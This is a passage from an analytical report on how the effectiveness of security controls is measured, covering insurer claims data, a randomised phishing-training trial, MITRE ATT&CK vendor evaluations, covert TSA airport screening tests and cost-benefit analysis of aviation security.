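Even if all the ratios were causal, the amount by which a control could still lower the overall incident rate would also depend on how many firms lacked it. Hardening had the largest ratio, 5.58, but only 4% of firms lacked it. With an overall incident rate of 9.6%, that ratio implies that about 45% of those firms had an incident, compared with 8.1% of the rest. If every firm had hardening, the overall rate would therefore fall only to 8.1%. If every firm had the seven-day target for high-severity flaws, which 76% lacked, the rate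 would fall to about 5.0%.

### A ranking from eighteen studies

Looking for results that several studies share can help get past the weaknesses of a single study. In 2021 Woods and Böhme reviewed the academic research to find out which security measures effectively reduce harm, and concluded that an answer was "unavailable based on current evidence". In 2024 Woods and Seymour produced a ranking of security measures.

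The earlier review relied on academic studies of the limited number of claims and incidents that become public. Woods and Seymour added the industry's own reports, which draw on those that don't. They included only studies from 2017 onwards that compared real organisations' controls with an outcome that mattered to the organisation. The 18 studies that qualified contained 128 variables. Because the studies defined controls and outcomes differently, Woods and Seymour did not average the effects, but looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

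Reducing the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, ranked first, and installing updates quickly ranked second. For example, the insurer Coalition found that customers with at least one unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. MFA, monitoring and tighter access control were also linked to fewer incidents, but less consistently or in fewer studies.

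Some of a company's attack surface comes with the size of its business, and no control can remove it. One of the 18 studies examined why some web hosting companies had more abuse on their servers, such as phishing pages, than others. The number of domains and internet addresses that a company managed explained 71% of the variation, since a company with a million websites will have more phishing pages than one with a thousand. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%, about a tenth of what size left unexplained. This doesn't prove that security hardly matters, because a control that every company used equally well would explain none of the variation, even if it prevented most attacks.

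A survey of Israeli firms found a much larger effect. Overall, 80% of firms reported an attack in the past year, compared with 42% of those with six basic controls: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, endpoint detection, encryption, and no unsupported software. If the controls caused the whole difference, they nearly halved the share of firms reporting an attack. But the firms reported their own controls and attacks. The researchers also did not publish the effect of each control, so the result does not show whether a firm needs all six.

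Counting claims can also give a different answer from adding up losses. According to the insurer At-Bay, 0.19% of firms that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers made a claim, compared with 0.14% of those that used Microsoft's cloud service and 0.07% of those that used Google's. But IBM found that moving to the cloud was associated with more expensive breaches. If breaches cost users of Microsoft's cloud service 36% more on average than firms with their own servers, the two groups would have the same expected losses.

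Woods and Seymour acknowledge a "searchlight effect", in which researchers study what they can easily see. Anyone can scan a firm's public servers for missing updates, but learning how its staff monitor the internal network requires the firm's cooperation. That partly explains why updates and attack surface have so much evidence behind them. A control may be missing from the ranking because it is hard to observe.

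Woods and Seymour also had ties to an insurer. The title page of *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* lists both at Coalition, whose claims report was one of the 18 studies, though they declared no conflict of interest. Insurers have a good reason to find out what prevents claims, since they pay for them. But Coalition's results influence the ranking, and few outsiders can check them against the original data.

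The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The later one is decent evidence about what a firm should do first, but it doesn't establish how many breaches any control prevents. On that question, the 2021 conclusion still holds for whole firms.

### When nearly every firm has the control

Marsh repeated its study in 2025 with thousands of organisations. By then 90% to 100% of them had MFA, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), and the share with a target date for fixing critical flaws had risen from 53% to 89% in two years. MFA had therefore become less useful for telling firms apart, as Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) points out. If 980 of 1,000 firms have a control, the other 20 will make perhaps two claims a year between them, far too few for a comparison, even if the control still works.

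Marsh studied how well firms used each control. *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), a press release about the study, reports that firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other MFA. The likelihood was also 10% lower for each additional quarter of a firm's computers that had endpoint detection. If these decreases multiply, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower the likelihood by about 34%.

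Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. This is odd, because rehearsals prepare a firm for what happens after an attacker gets in. They may help staff contain an intrusion before it becomes serious, and Marsh argues that planning also encourages better security in general. But well-run firms are also more likely to hold rehearsals. If a measure with so little direct effect on break-ins is associated with a 13% difference, the 9% difference for better MFA could easily also reflect how well firms are run. Google's tests of taps and text messages are better evidence that the type of MFA matters.

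*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that insurers still struggle to tell customers apart by their level of risk, partly because they see little of what happens inside a customer's network. Many incidents still begin with phishing, weak passwords, missing updates or badly configured systems. This can be true even though nearly all of Marsh's clients report using MFA, because a firm can say it uses MFA and still leave some accounts unprotected. Most firms are also missing from the data, since only about 10% of small and medium-sized businesses worldwide have cyber insurance.

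### A randomised trial of phishing training

Random assignment removes confounding, and a large hospital system has shown that it is feasible in security. Over eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, randomly divided into five groups of about 3,950. People who click the link in such an email normally see a page of training. In this study, four groups received different kinds of training after a click, and the fifth saw only an error message.

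Ho and colleagues found that trained employees' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average. Their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower after adjusting for factors such as which emails they had received. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it is small compared with the differences between emails. About 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about a vacation policy change. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

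If the hospital had sent the vacation email in the first month and the password email in the last, clicks would have fallen by 94%. Without the untrained group, the hospital or a training company could have wrongly attributed that drop to the training.

The trial also showed that training did so little because only people who click see it, typically about 10% of staff in a given month, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later than those who started one and gave up. But employees decided for themselves whether to finish, so this comparison has the same weakness as the claims data. Ho and colleagues argue that the training itself probably helped, because people who completed the non-interactive version did no better than those who didn't complete it. That is reasonable but not conclusive,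 since finishing the interactive version required answering every question, which more careful employees may have been more likely to do.

Earlier randomised trials also give little support to this kind of training. One found no significant difference, and another, with 14,000 employees, found that trained staff did worse. In a later, smaller trial, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning people of the consequences of clicking.

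These results cast doubt on Marsh McLennan's ratio of 1.76 for simulated phishing, which would mean 43% fewer claims. If training lowers the odds of a click by about a tenth, it can hardly prevent 43% of all claims, many of which don't involve phishing. The comparison isn't exact, because the hospital's untrained group also received the simulated emails, and the trial therefore did not measure whether the emails alone make people more careful. Still, the more likely explanation for most of the 43% is that firms that run simulations are more careful and would have had fewer claims anyway.

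The trial measured clicks, which are only a proxy for harm. One hospital system has too few breaches for a randomised trial to measure a control's effect on them, but an insurer could randomise firms, much as the government could with Cyber Essentials certificates. At an incident rate of 9.6%, a one-year trial would need about 1,400 firms in each group, with and without a new control, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 31% reduction, the effect that MFA appeared to have in 2023. Detecting the 9% difference between phishing-resistant MFA and other kinds would take about 17,500 firms in each group, so several insurers would probably have to run the trial together.

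## MITRE's tests of security products against known attack techniques

A trial that waits for real attacks needs thousands of firms, but testers can avoid the wait by staging attacks themselves. The best-known tests of this kind come from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs several cybersecurity programmes for the government. Since 2018, MITRE has tested commercial security products by imitating known hacker groups, and has published what each product detected.

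### A catalogue and a staged attack

The tests use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' methods that MITRE introduced in 2015. The catalogue groups methods by tactic, which is the attacker's immediate goal, such as stealing passwords or collecting files. Each tactic has several techniques, and attackers can carry out each technique in many ways, called procedures. SC Media cites a study in which 81% of enterprises in the US, the UK and Australia used ATT&CK. Some risk models for AI also break attacks into ATT&CK steps.

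Vendors volunteer their products for the tests. Most are endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which record what happens on a company's computers, warn the security team about suspicious activity and can block it. According to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE's analysts begin each round by choosing a group of attackers and studying public reports of its methods. A second team uses those methods to design a complete break-in on a model network, and a third works out what a good product should detect. The testers then carry out the attack step by step and record what each product shows.

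*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed about 16,400 detections from the first four rounds. By the fourth round, each attack step had one of five possible results.

| Result | What the product showed |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Telemetry | A record of the event, but no warning |
| General | A warning that something malicious had happened |
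| Tactic | A warning that also explained the attacker's aim |
| Technique | A warning that explained both the aim and the method |

MITRE also records whether a detection came late or appeared only after the vendor changed the product's settings. It lets the attack run to the end in these tests so that every product faces every step. In 2020 MITRE added separate protection tests, in which products may block the attack.

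### The rounds so far

| Round | Attackers imitated | Participants | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | APT3 | 12 | Windows computers only |
| 2019 | APT29 | 21 | A record of the data behind each detection |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 | Linux servers and protection tests |
| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 | Only the most detailed detection of each step counted |
| 2024 | Two ransomware groups and North Korean hackers | 19 | Apple computers, harmless background activity, and counts of alerts and false alarms |
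| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 | Cloud systems and the attackers' early reconnaissance |

There was also a round in 2023, with 29 participants according to Techzine.

In 2022, half of the products recorded more than 85% of the attack steps, and half gave warnings for at least 90% of the steps they recorded. A product at both medians would have warned about roughly 77% of the steps. Shen and colleagues found that the average share of recorded steps that led to a warning rose from 69.8% in 2020 to 85.5% in 2022. The products probably improved, but the 2022 attack may also have been easier to recognise. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, warns against comparing rounds because the attacks differ so much, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

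A product that detects a technique in one round may miss it when a different group of attackers uses it in the next. Every product recorded attackers packing up stolen files in 2020, but only one of 30 did in 2022, when the attackers used a different procedure. Shen and colleagues conclude that techniques are too broad a unit for measuring what a product can detect. The security testing company NetSPI calls the evaluations a "small-scale snapshot" of what attackers could do.

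### Several winners from the same data

MITRE publishes the results for each step but gives no overall score or ranking. MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE foundation that used to run the tests, said there was no "winner". Vendors have nevertheless named winners. After the 2022 round, TechSpective (2022) announced that the vendor Cybereason had the best results in the history of the tests. Viscusi, in *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, reported that SentinelOne advertised 100% detection with no delays and 88% fewer alerts than other vendors in 2024. Palo Alto Networks claimed to have identified the technique at every step in its last two rounds, without delays or changes to its settings.

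In 2025 CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection, 100% protection and no false alarms, according to SecuritySenses' *CrowdStrike Leads the Way in the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*. Sophos also claimed 100% detection that year, but according to a footnote, this was in the run after configuration changes.

These claims can all be true because each vendor chooses what to count. After the 2020 round, CrowdStrike said it had detected all 20 steps of the attack. Those steps consisted of 174 substeps, and Shen and colleagues found that CrowdStrike's product had missed 22 of them. It had recorded another 88 without giving a warning, which leaves warnings for 64 substeps, or 37%. (Another figure in the same paper implies about 70.)

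A vendor can count a step as detected if its product noticed any part of it. Suppose each of the 20 steps has nine substeps and a product has a 40% chance of noticing each one. The chance that it notices at least one substep in a given step is 1 − 0.6⁹, or about 99%, so it has about an 82% chance of detecting "all 20 steps" while missing most of the substeps. The vendor Cynet complained that a competitor had advertised 100% detection without mentioning that it had missed a third of the substeps.

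In *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, the research firm Forrester points out that some steps in the test are things ordinary users also do, such as opening a command window. A product that gave a warning every time would be unbearable in an office.

### From detecting an attack to stopping it

The protection tests come closer to what a buyer wants to know. Twenty-two vendors each took part in up to nine of them in 2022, and their products blocked 152 of 193 attacks, or 79%. The rate ranged from 95% in the two easiest tests to 53% in a test on Linux.

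Those figures count an attack as blocked even if the product acted late, by which time a firm could have lost data. In two of the tests, 21 of the 22 products blocked the attack. In one, 19 had done so by the time the attacker's intentions were obvious. In the other, only half had, and the rest let the attacker start collecting information about the system first.

Some of the low rates may underestimate the products. MITRE had split one long attack into several short tests, and products did worse on most of these, probably because they had less context. For example, copying system information is much more suspicious after a strange program has arrived by email than on its own, when an administrator could be doing it.

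A perfect score for protection can also rest on very few attacks. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes seven protection tests in the 2025 round. One contained only harmless activity, to see whether products would block it. MITRE dropped another because the staged attack was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration, which left five attacks. A product that stops only 55% of such attacks has a 5% chance of stopping all five. If all 11 participants were that weak, there would be a 43% chance that at least one could advertise 100% protection.

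The vendors also have advantages that their customers lack. In January 2024, MITRE (2024) announced that the next round would cover ransomware and North Korean attacks on Apple computers. It published the results in December, so vendors had months to prepare for those kinds of attack. Vendors' own experts also run the products during the test. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* explains that they can use an optional fourth day to change the product and repeat steps to try for a better result. TechSpective (2025) says the process has at times encouraged "teaching to the test". A customer with one overworked administrator may get much less out of the same product, and can't repeat a real attack after adjusting the settings.

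A warning doesn't reduce risk if nobody acts on it. MITRE did not count alerts before 2024, and according to Forrester, some vendors' products issued thousands in a single scenario. In 2025 some products still produced hundreds, while those from CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful, partly because they grouped related alerts. If a security team receives 500 alerts a day and has time to investigate 50, picked at random, then a break-in that causes only one alert has a 10% chance of being investigated that day, even though the product detected it.

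Exercises on live networks test the staff as well as the product, as covert tests of airport screening do. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that US government testers took over central systems at two organisations, and that only one organisation's security team detected and contained the first intrusion. Two organisations are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but such an exercise can reveal that staff leave warnings unread, which a product test cannot.

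Real attackers also change their methods when something blocks them, while MITRE's testers follow a plan. The tests therefore provide no estimate of displacement.

### What a failure reveals

A bad result is more informative than a good one, because a product that misses an attack its makers had months to prepare for will probably miss the same attack in an ordinary office. AhnLab's product recorded about 52% of the attack steps in 2020, when it seemed largely unable to monitor files or network traffic, and 76% in 2022. Eight of the 30 products in the 2022 round did not support Linux. In 2025 the products of Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked harmless activity, and many vendors had trouble with attacks that came from devices without their software.

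MITRE also publishes its methods and results, so outsiders can check a vendor's advertising. Shen and colleagues could contradict CrowdStrike's claim of 100% because they had the result for each substep. Nobody can check the 92% claimed for Cyber Essentials this way. The published procedures let other researchers reconstruct the attacks. But MITRE does not release the underlying system logs, so developers can't test a new product on the same data and compare it with the others.

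### Why large vendors left

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would skip that year's round, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September. All three said they wanted to use the resources to develop their products. Clancy agreed that the test takes a lot of staff time, but told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE may also have made it too hard. MITRE had stopped holding a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. A product manager at another vendor, ManageEngine, cited the new alert counts and the cloud systems, which the test had not included before.

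Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, said the tests had become "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of better security. CrowdStrike took part and advertised its perfect score three months later.

If vendors that expect to do badly stay away, the published results will make the whole market look better than it is. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks may have stayed away for a different reason, because both had advertised perfect detection the year before. A vendor with a perfect score has little to gain from another round and could score lower if the test is harder.

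MITRE promised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results" for the 2026 round, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026). A common score would make it harder for vendors to pick their own measures of success, but would also give them more reason to prepare for the test and neglect other threats.

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) describes a new rival test, PIVOT, from the British company SE Labs. Its testers follow each attack to the end, so that buyers can tell whether a product prevented serious harm or only noticed the attacker. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Sophos have joined. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027, and will first let analysts from Forrester and another research firm, Gartner, examine the evidence.

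### Letting people attack the defences

Human attackers who choose their own route can show whether a control stops them or just makes them try something else. In *Control effectiveness*, Erola, Axon and colleagues (2021) used a capture-the-flag exercise to study security controls at the University of Oxford. Participants in such an exercise try to break into prepared systems and retrieve a hidden "flag" that proves they got in. The researchers wanted better estimates of the risk that remains after an organisation installs its controls. Insurers need these estimates too.

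The same team had found that asking experts was not enough. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), in *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, asked 30 security practitioners to rate 20 common controls. Every control's typical rating was "effective" or "very effective". When asked to name up to three of the most effective controls, the practitioners gave none more than seven votes. They also tended to give slightly higher ratings to controls they thought organisations seldom used, possibly because people expect more from a control when they have had little chance to see it fail.

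An experiment can measure a control's effect with few attempts, because researchers don't have to wait for attackers. Suppose half of all attempts succeed without a control and a quarter succeed with it. Fewer than 60 attempts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas the earlier ransomware example needed 4,700 firms per group. Researchers can also assign attackers to the two groups at random, which removes confounding. Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues (2023) propose estimating the risk of a break-in this way, with capture-the-flag exercises and practice networks, instead of relying on past incidents or counts of software flaws.

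The attempts have to come from many different people, because someone who has broken in once will find it easier the next time. Skilled attackers are expensive to hire, and they behave differently in a contest. They know there is something to find, they run no risk of arrest, they usually have hours instead of months, and they can't give up and attack a different company. *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* objects that these contests rarely measure how attackers think and make decisions. It recommends larger controlled experiments, such as the Tularosa Study, which tested how human attackers respond to deception.

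Even a well-designed exercise measures only susceptibility to attack. To estimate how many break-ins a control would prevent, a firm also needs records of how often real attackers try.

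## Covert tests of airport screening

Measuring how much airport screening reduces risk is hard for the same reasons as in computer security. Attackers adapt, disasters are rare, and nobody can count the attackers the checkpoint deterred. But airports have the advantage of a direct measure of how often screening fails, because undercover testers regularly try to get fake weapons past screeners who don't know they are being tested.

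### 67 misses in 70 tests

The best-known result leaked in June 2015. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), an internal watchdog, and the screeners worked for the department's Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, but a spokesperson said such numbers "never look good out of context". The department reassigned TSA's acting head.

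The miss rate was 96%, which most news reports rounded to 95%. If the 70 tests were a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from 88% to 99%. The inspector general, Roth (2015), told Congress in *TSA* that the tests covered eight airports, large and small, though ABC reported dozens. Those eight are a small share of the country's 450 airports, but Roth found consistent results at all eight, so a few bad airports can't explain the failures.

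Later rates also come from leaks.

| Tests | Misses | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Eight airports, 2015 | 67 of 70 | Leak, confirmed by officials |
| Minneapolis, April 2016 | 9 of 12 | Unnamed sources |
| Minneapolis, mid-2017 | 17 of 18 | Two unnamed sources |
| Several airports, 2017 | About 80% | One unnamed source |

The 2017 Minneapolis figure is weak because the testers stopped once the failure rate reached 95%, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis airport fails 95 percent of security tests, sources say*. Stopping when results look worst overstates the failure rate. People are also less likely to leak a good result. The 80% figure comes from *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017). Kerley and Cook asked their source whether the failure rate was 80%, and the source replied, "You are in the ballpark."

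That source called the result an improvement. If both figures are right, screeners went from catching 4% of the fake weapons to 20%. But the 2017 tests may have been easier.

The official summaries leave out rates, which keeps useful information from attackers but also protects TSA from embarrassment. In DHS OIG (2017), the inspector general's office reports only that testers found faults in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures. DHS OIG (2019) called the problems "persistent and troubling" after four rounds of tests since 2014. In 2022 the office published *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA’s Checked Baggage Screening*. The public can therefore learn that screening has weaknesses, but not whether it is improving.

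### Tests that screeners saw coming

TSA also tests its screeners itself, far more often than the inspector general does. The Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests run by TSA staff at local airports with the same tests run by teams from headquarters, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. At checkpoints, screeners caught more fake weapons in the local tests, by a wider margin than TSA's quality standard allowed.

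The screeners probably knew about many of the local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener told GAO that colleagues often recognised tests because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched but failed many of those run by headquarters. TSA had been reporting the local detection rates to the Office of Management and Budget as a measure of its performance.

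Details of the inspector general's tests have also leaked. According to Defense Daily, a 2009 investigation found that a TSA message to airports had described covert testers and their methods. A senior TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes, but never told the inspector general that the message had compromised the tests.

GAO also criticised the choice of tests. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attacks that used the faster lanes for passengers it considers low-risk, but only one of the 30 scenarios that local staff and headquarters teams tested in 2017 involved those lanes. The managers said they wanted to cover the full range of screening procedures. That is a sensible way to find out what screeners need to practise, but the resulting detection rate is an average over procedures, not the average over likely attacks that a buyer of security would want.

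TSA was slow to act on the results. GAO had asked TSA in 2008 to record why screeners failed. By 2019 TSA's testers were choosing from three causes (lack of knowledge, lack of skill, or not taking a procedure seriously enough), but some picked the same one whenever they had ruled out the other two. From 2015, another TSA office submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, but TSA had not formally resolved any by September 2018.

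TSA later concluded that its results were too unreliable for national analysis. In March 2020 it introduced a new programme with specially trained testers, standard test items and a nationally representative sample of airports. GAO has since closed all nine of its recommendations as implemented. The new programme's results should show whether detection is improving, but only some people are allowed to see them.

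### How much risk remains

A miss rate of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of the risk remains, because the checkpoint may also discourage people from trying. If other defences stay the same,

Share of risk remaining = (1 − share of attackers deterred) × miss rate

Covert tests measure how often screeners miss an attacker, but they can't measure deterrence. Suppose ten people would try to attack planes over a decade if there were no checkpoint, and the checkpoint deters eight of them. Even if screeners have a 96% chance of missing each of the other two, the checkpoint cuts the risk by about 81%. With the same miss rate and no deterrence, it cuts the risk by only 4%.

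Officials often respond to bad test results by pointing to other layers of security. After the Minneapolis tests, one reply quoted by Fox News described the checkpoint as "but one element" of a process that starts when a passenger books. Other layers make flying safer, but they don't make the checkpoint more effective. Suppose intelligence work, locked cockpit doors and alert passengers stop 90% of attacks. Without a checkpoint, 10% of attacks would succeed, and with a checkpoint that misses 96%, 9.6% would. Most attacks would fail either way, and the checkpoint would lower the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

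The other layers of security also have gaps, and Roth's testers found some layers "simply missing". Intelligence services helped stop a plot against transatlantic flights in 2006, but they had not known about 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 2001. Roth therefore argued that there is no easy substitute for screening every passenger.

Another common defence is that the testers are unrealistically good. In 2013 John Pistole, then the head of TSA, called them "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the screeners would do. This may be fair for some tests, but it doesn't explain the result in 2015, when the testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training". But even an untrained auditor has an easier job than a terrorist, because the auditor's bomb doesn't have to work and getting caught doesn't mean prison. The men who tried to blow up airliners in December 2001 and on Christmas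 Day 2009 both got their bombs on board, but neither brought down his plane.

### When deterrence could be measured

Researchers could estimate deterrence when attacks were common. Hijackers seized more than 20 American planes a year around 1970. In 1973 the United States began screening every passenger, and hijackings almost stopped. William Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961–1976* (1978) estimated that without mandatory screening there would have been between 41 and 67 more hijackings over the next four years. Such an estimate has to separate the effect of screening from the effects of other changes, such as Cuba's agreement in 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers. But the drop was so large and sudden that screening probably had a substantial effect.

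Some attackers seem to have switched to other methods. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. This is some of the best evidence of displacement for any control, and they could gather it only because there were so many attacks to count.

Attacks are now too rare to show how well airport screening works, and a period without any could also mean that nobody tried. Kip Hawley, who ran TSA from 2005 to 2009, nonetheless argued in an *Economist* debate in 2012 that more than six billion safe passenger arrivals since September 2001 showed that security had succeeded. The years before 2001 might have seemed reassuring by the same measure, but a former special agent of the Federal Aviation Administration says in CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport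 security more convenient* that the government knew about the weaknesses before the attacks.

The absence of attacks is more informative when combined with the test results. Suppose that screeners miss 96% of attackers and that other defenses stop half of those who get through. With an average of one attempt a year, the chance of 14 years without a successful attack would be about 0.1%. With an average of one attempt a decade, it would be about 51%. So either attempts were rare or the other defenses worked extremely well. If attempts were rare, neither the tests nor the absence of successful attacks can show whether the checkpoint deterred attackers or few people wanted to attack planes.

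### Security theatre

Schneier's 2003 book *Beyond Fear* popularised the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer but do little to make them safer. Schneier has often argued that only two changes since 2001 have made flying safer: stronger cockpit doors, and passengers who know they have to fight back. In this view, much of the rest protects against the previous plot, and terrorists can respond by choosing another weapon or target.

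In *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007), Schneier partly defended security theatre. Some American hospitals put electronic bracelets on newborn babies, which set off an alarm if anyone carries the baby out of the ward. The chance of an abduction was about one in 375,000, so the bracelets could prevent very little harm, but they were cheap and reassured parents. Schneier made the same argument about the sealed packaging that drug companies introduced after someone poisoned bottles of Tylenol, a painkiller, in 1982. A determined poisoner could get around the seal, but people had become more afraid of medicine than the danger justified. Schneier concluded that theatre is useful when it brings exaggerated fear closer to the real risk, but harmful when it makes people feel safer than they are or takes money from measures that work.

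Airport screening is harder to justify than the bracelets because it costs far more. Visible guards and searches may also remind passengers of terrorism and make them more afraid. But a measure that fools passengers may fool attackers too, just as a fake security camera can deter a burglar who thinks it is real. The 67 misses are therefore strong evidence against the claim that screeners catch most weapons, but much weaker evidence that the checkpoint is only theatre. However, a leaked miss rate may weaken deterrence that depends on a false belief.

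Schneier (2015), in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, wrote of the leaked results, "This isn't good". In an essay for CNN that week, Schneier argued that screening doesn't have to be perfect, because even a moderate chance of arrest will deter most people planning an attack. A miss rate of 95% was too high by this standard, but 20% would be acceptable. The argument is plausible for a group that has spent months on a plot and has few recruits, but someone acting alone on impulse may not consider the odds.

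### The number of attacks that would justify the cost

In *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart tried to compare the cost of aviation security with its benefits. They assumed that without the measures added after 2001, attacks like those of September 11 would kill about 300 people a year, or 3,000 once a decade. They estimated what share of these deaths each measure prevented.

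| | Stronger cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Estimated cut in risk | 16.7% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

Air marshals, the armed officers who travel among passengers, have a small estimated effect because they are on at most a tenth of flights. American regulators were usually willing to spend between $1 million and $10 million to save a life. By that standard, the cockpit doors were worth their cost but the marshals were not.

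The cuts in risk are judgments that no experiment supports, but large errors in them would not change the conclusion. If the marshals were ten times as effective as Mueller and Stewart assumed, they would still cost $18 million per life saved. If the doors were only a tenth as effective, they would cost $8 million per life saved, still within the range. A choice between two measures that cost about the same would depend much more on these guesses.

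The number of future attacks is even harder to estimate, so Mueller and Stewart often use break-even analysis, which asks how many attempts there would have to be for a measure to pay for itself:

Break-even attempts per year = yearly cost / (loss from a successful attack × cut in the chance of success)

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and lowers an attack's chance of success by five percentage points, say from 50% to 45%. If a successful attack would cost $50 billion, the measure saves an average of $2.5 billion per attempt. It pays for itself if there are at least 0.4 attempts a year, or two every five years. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed reduction in the attack's chance of success and the assumed loss from a successful attack.

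| Loss from a successful attack | Cut of 5 points | Cut of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 10 attempts a year | 2.5 a year |
| $50 billion | 0.4 a year | 0.1 a year |
| $200 billion | 0.1 a year | 0.025 a year |

Covert tests can help estimate how much a checkpoint reduces an attack's chance of success. If screeners catch 4% of attackers, and half of the attacks would otherwise succeed, the checkpoint lowers the chance of success by about two percentage points. If a successful attack would cause a $50 billion loss, there would have to be about one attempt a year to justify spending $1 billion a year on the checkpoint. If screeners catch 20%, the reduction is ten points, and one attempt every five years is enough.

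Deterrence can change the result even more. If the measure that lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45% also persuades three in ten attackers to give up, the break-even point falls from 0.4 attempts a year to about 0.11, including the attempts that the measure deters. If those attackers instead attack a crowded railway station and do as much damage, most of this extra benefit disappears.

Mueller and Stewart applied the method to full-body scanners in 2011. They put the cost at $1.2 billion a year, the loss from a successful bombing at $2 billion to $50 billion, and the reduction in risk at 5% to 10%. On average, the scanners would pay for themselves only if attacks from US airports happened more than once every two years. In a 2013 paper they found that air marshals would pay for themselves only if there were more than two otherwise successful attacks a year. A second barrier to protect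 the cockpit while its door is open is cheap enough to pay for itself with one such attack every 200 years.

A critic can object that another attack on the scale of 2001 would cost far more than $50 billion, or that people reasonably want more protection from terrorism than from accidents. The formula can easily include both objections. If the loss were $200 billion, the measure in the example would need to face only one attempted attack a decade to justify its cost. The method doesn't predict how many attacks to expect, but like Soo Hoo's decision analysis, it shows which numbers are in dispute.

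### Keeping shoes on

On 8 July 2025 the United States stopped requiring most passengers to take off their shoes at the checkpoint, a rare case of a government removing a security measure. The rule had followed the attempted shoe bombing in December 2001. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, was "fully confident" that newer technology and several layers of screening would keep passengers safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*.

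The inspector general's covert tests suggested otherwise. The office warned Noem in August 2025, and in November it completed a classified report that reportedly described a "significant security vulnerability". CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, not including TSA's leaders, who would have had to fix the problem. Noem told Congress that the department had carried out all of the report's recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that the office had received no evidence of this. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, Senator Tammy Duckworth called the change "a reckless act" and demanded that the department reverse it.

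Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, defended the policy at a House hearing in November 2026. *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’* (Price, 2026) reports his claim that it had never put travellers at risk. The lack of an attack since the change is weak evidence for this. If someone attempts such an attack once a decade on average, the chance of no attempt in the first 16 months is about 87%, regardless of what screeners can detect.

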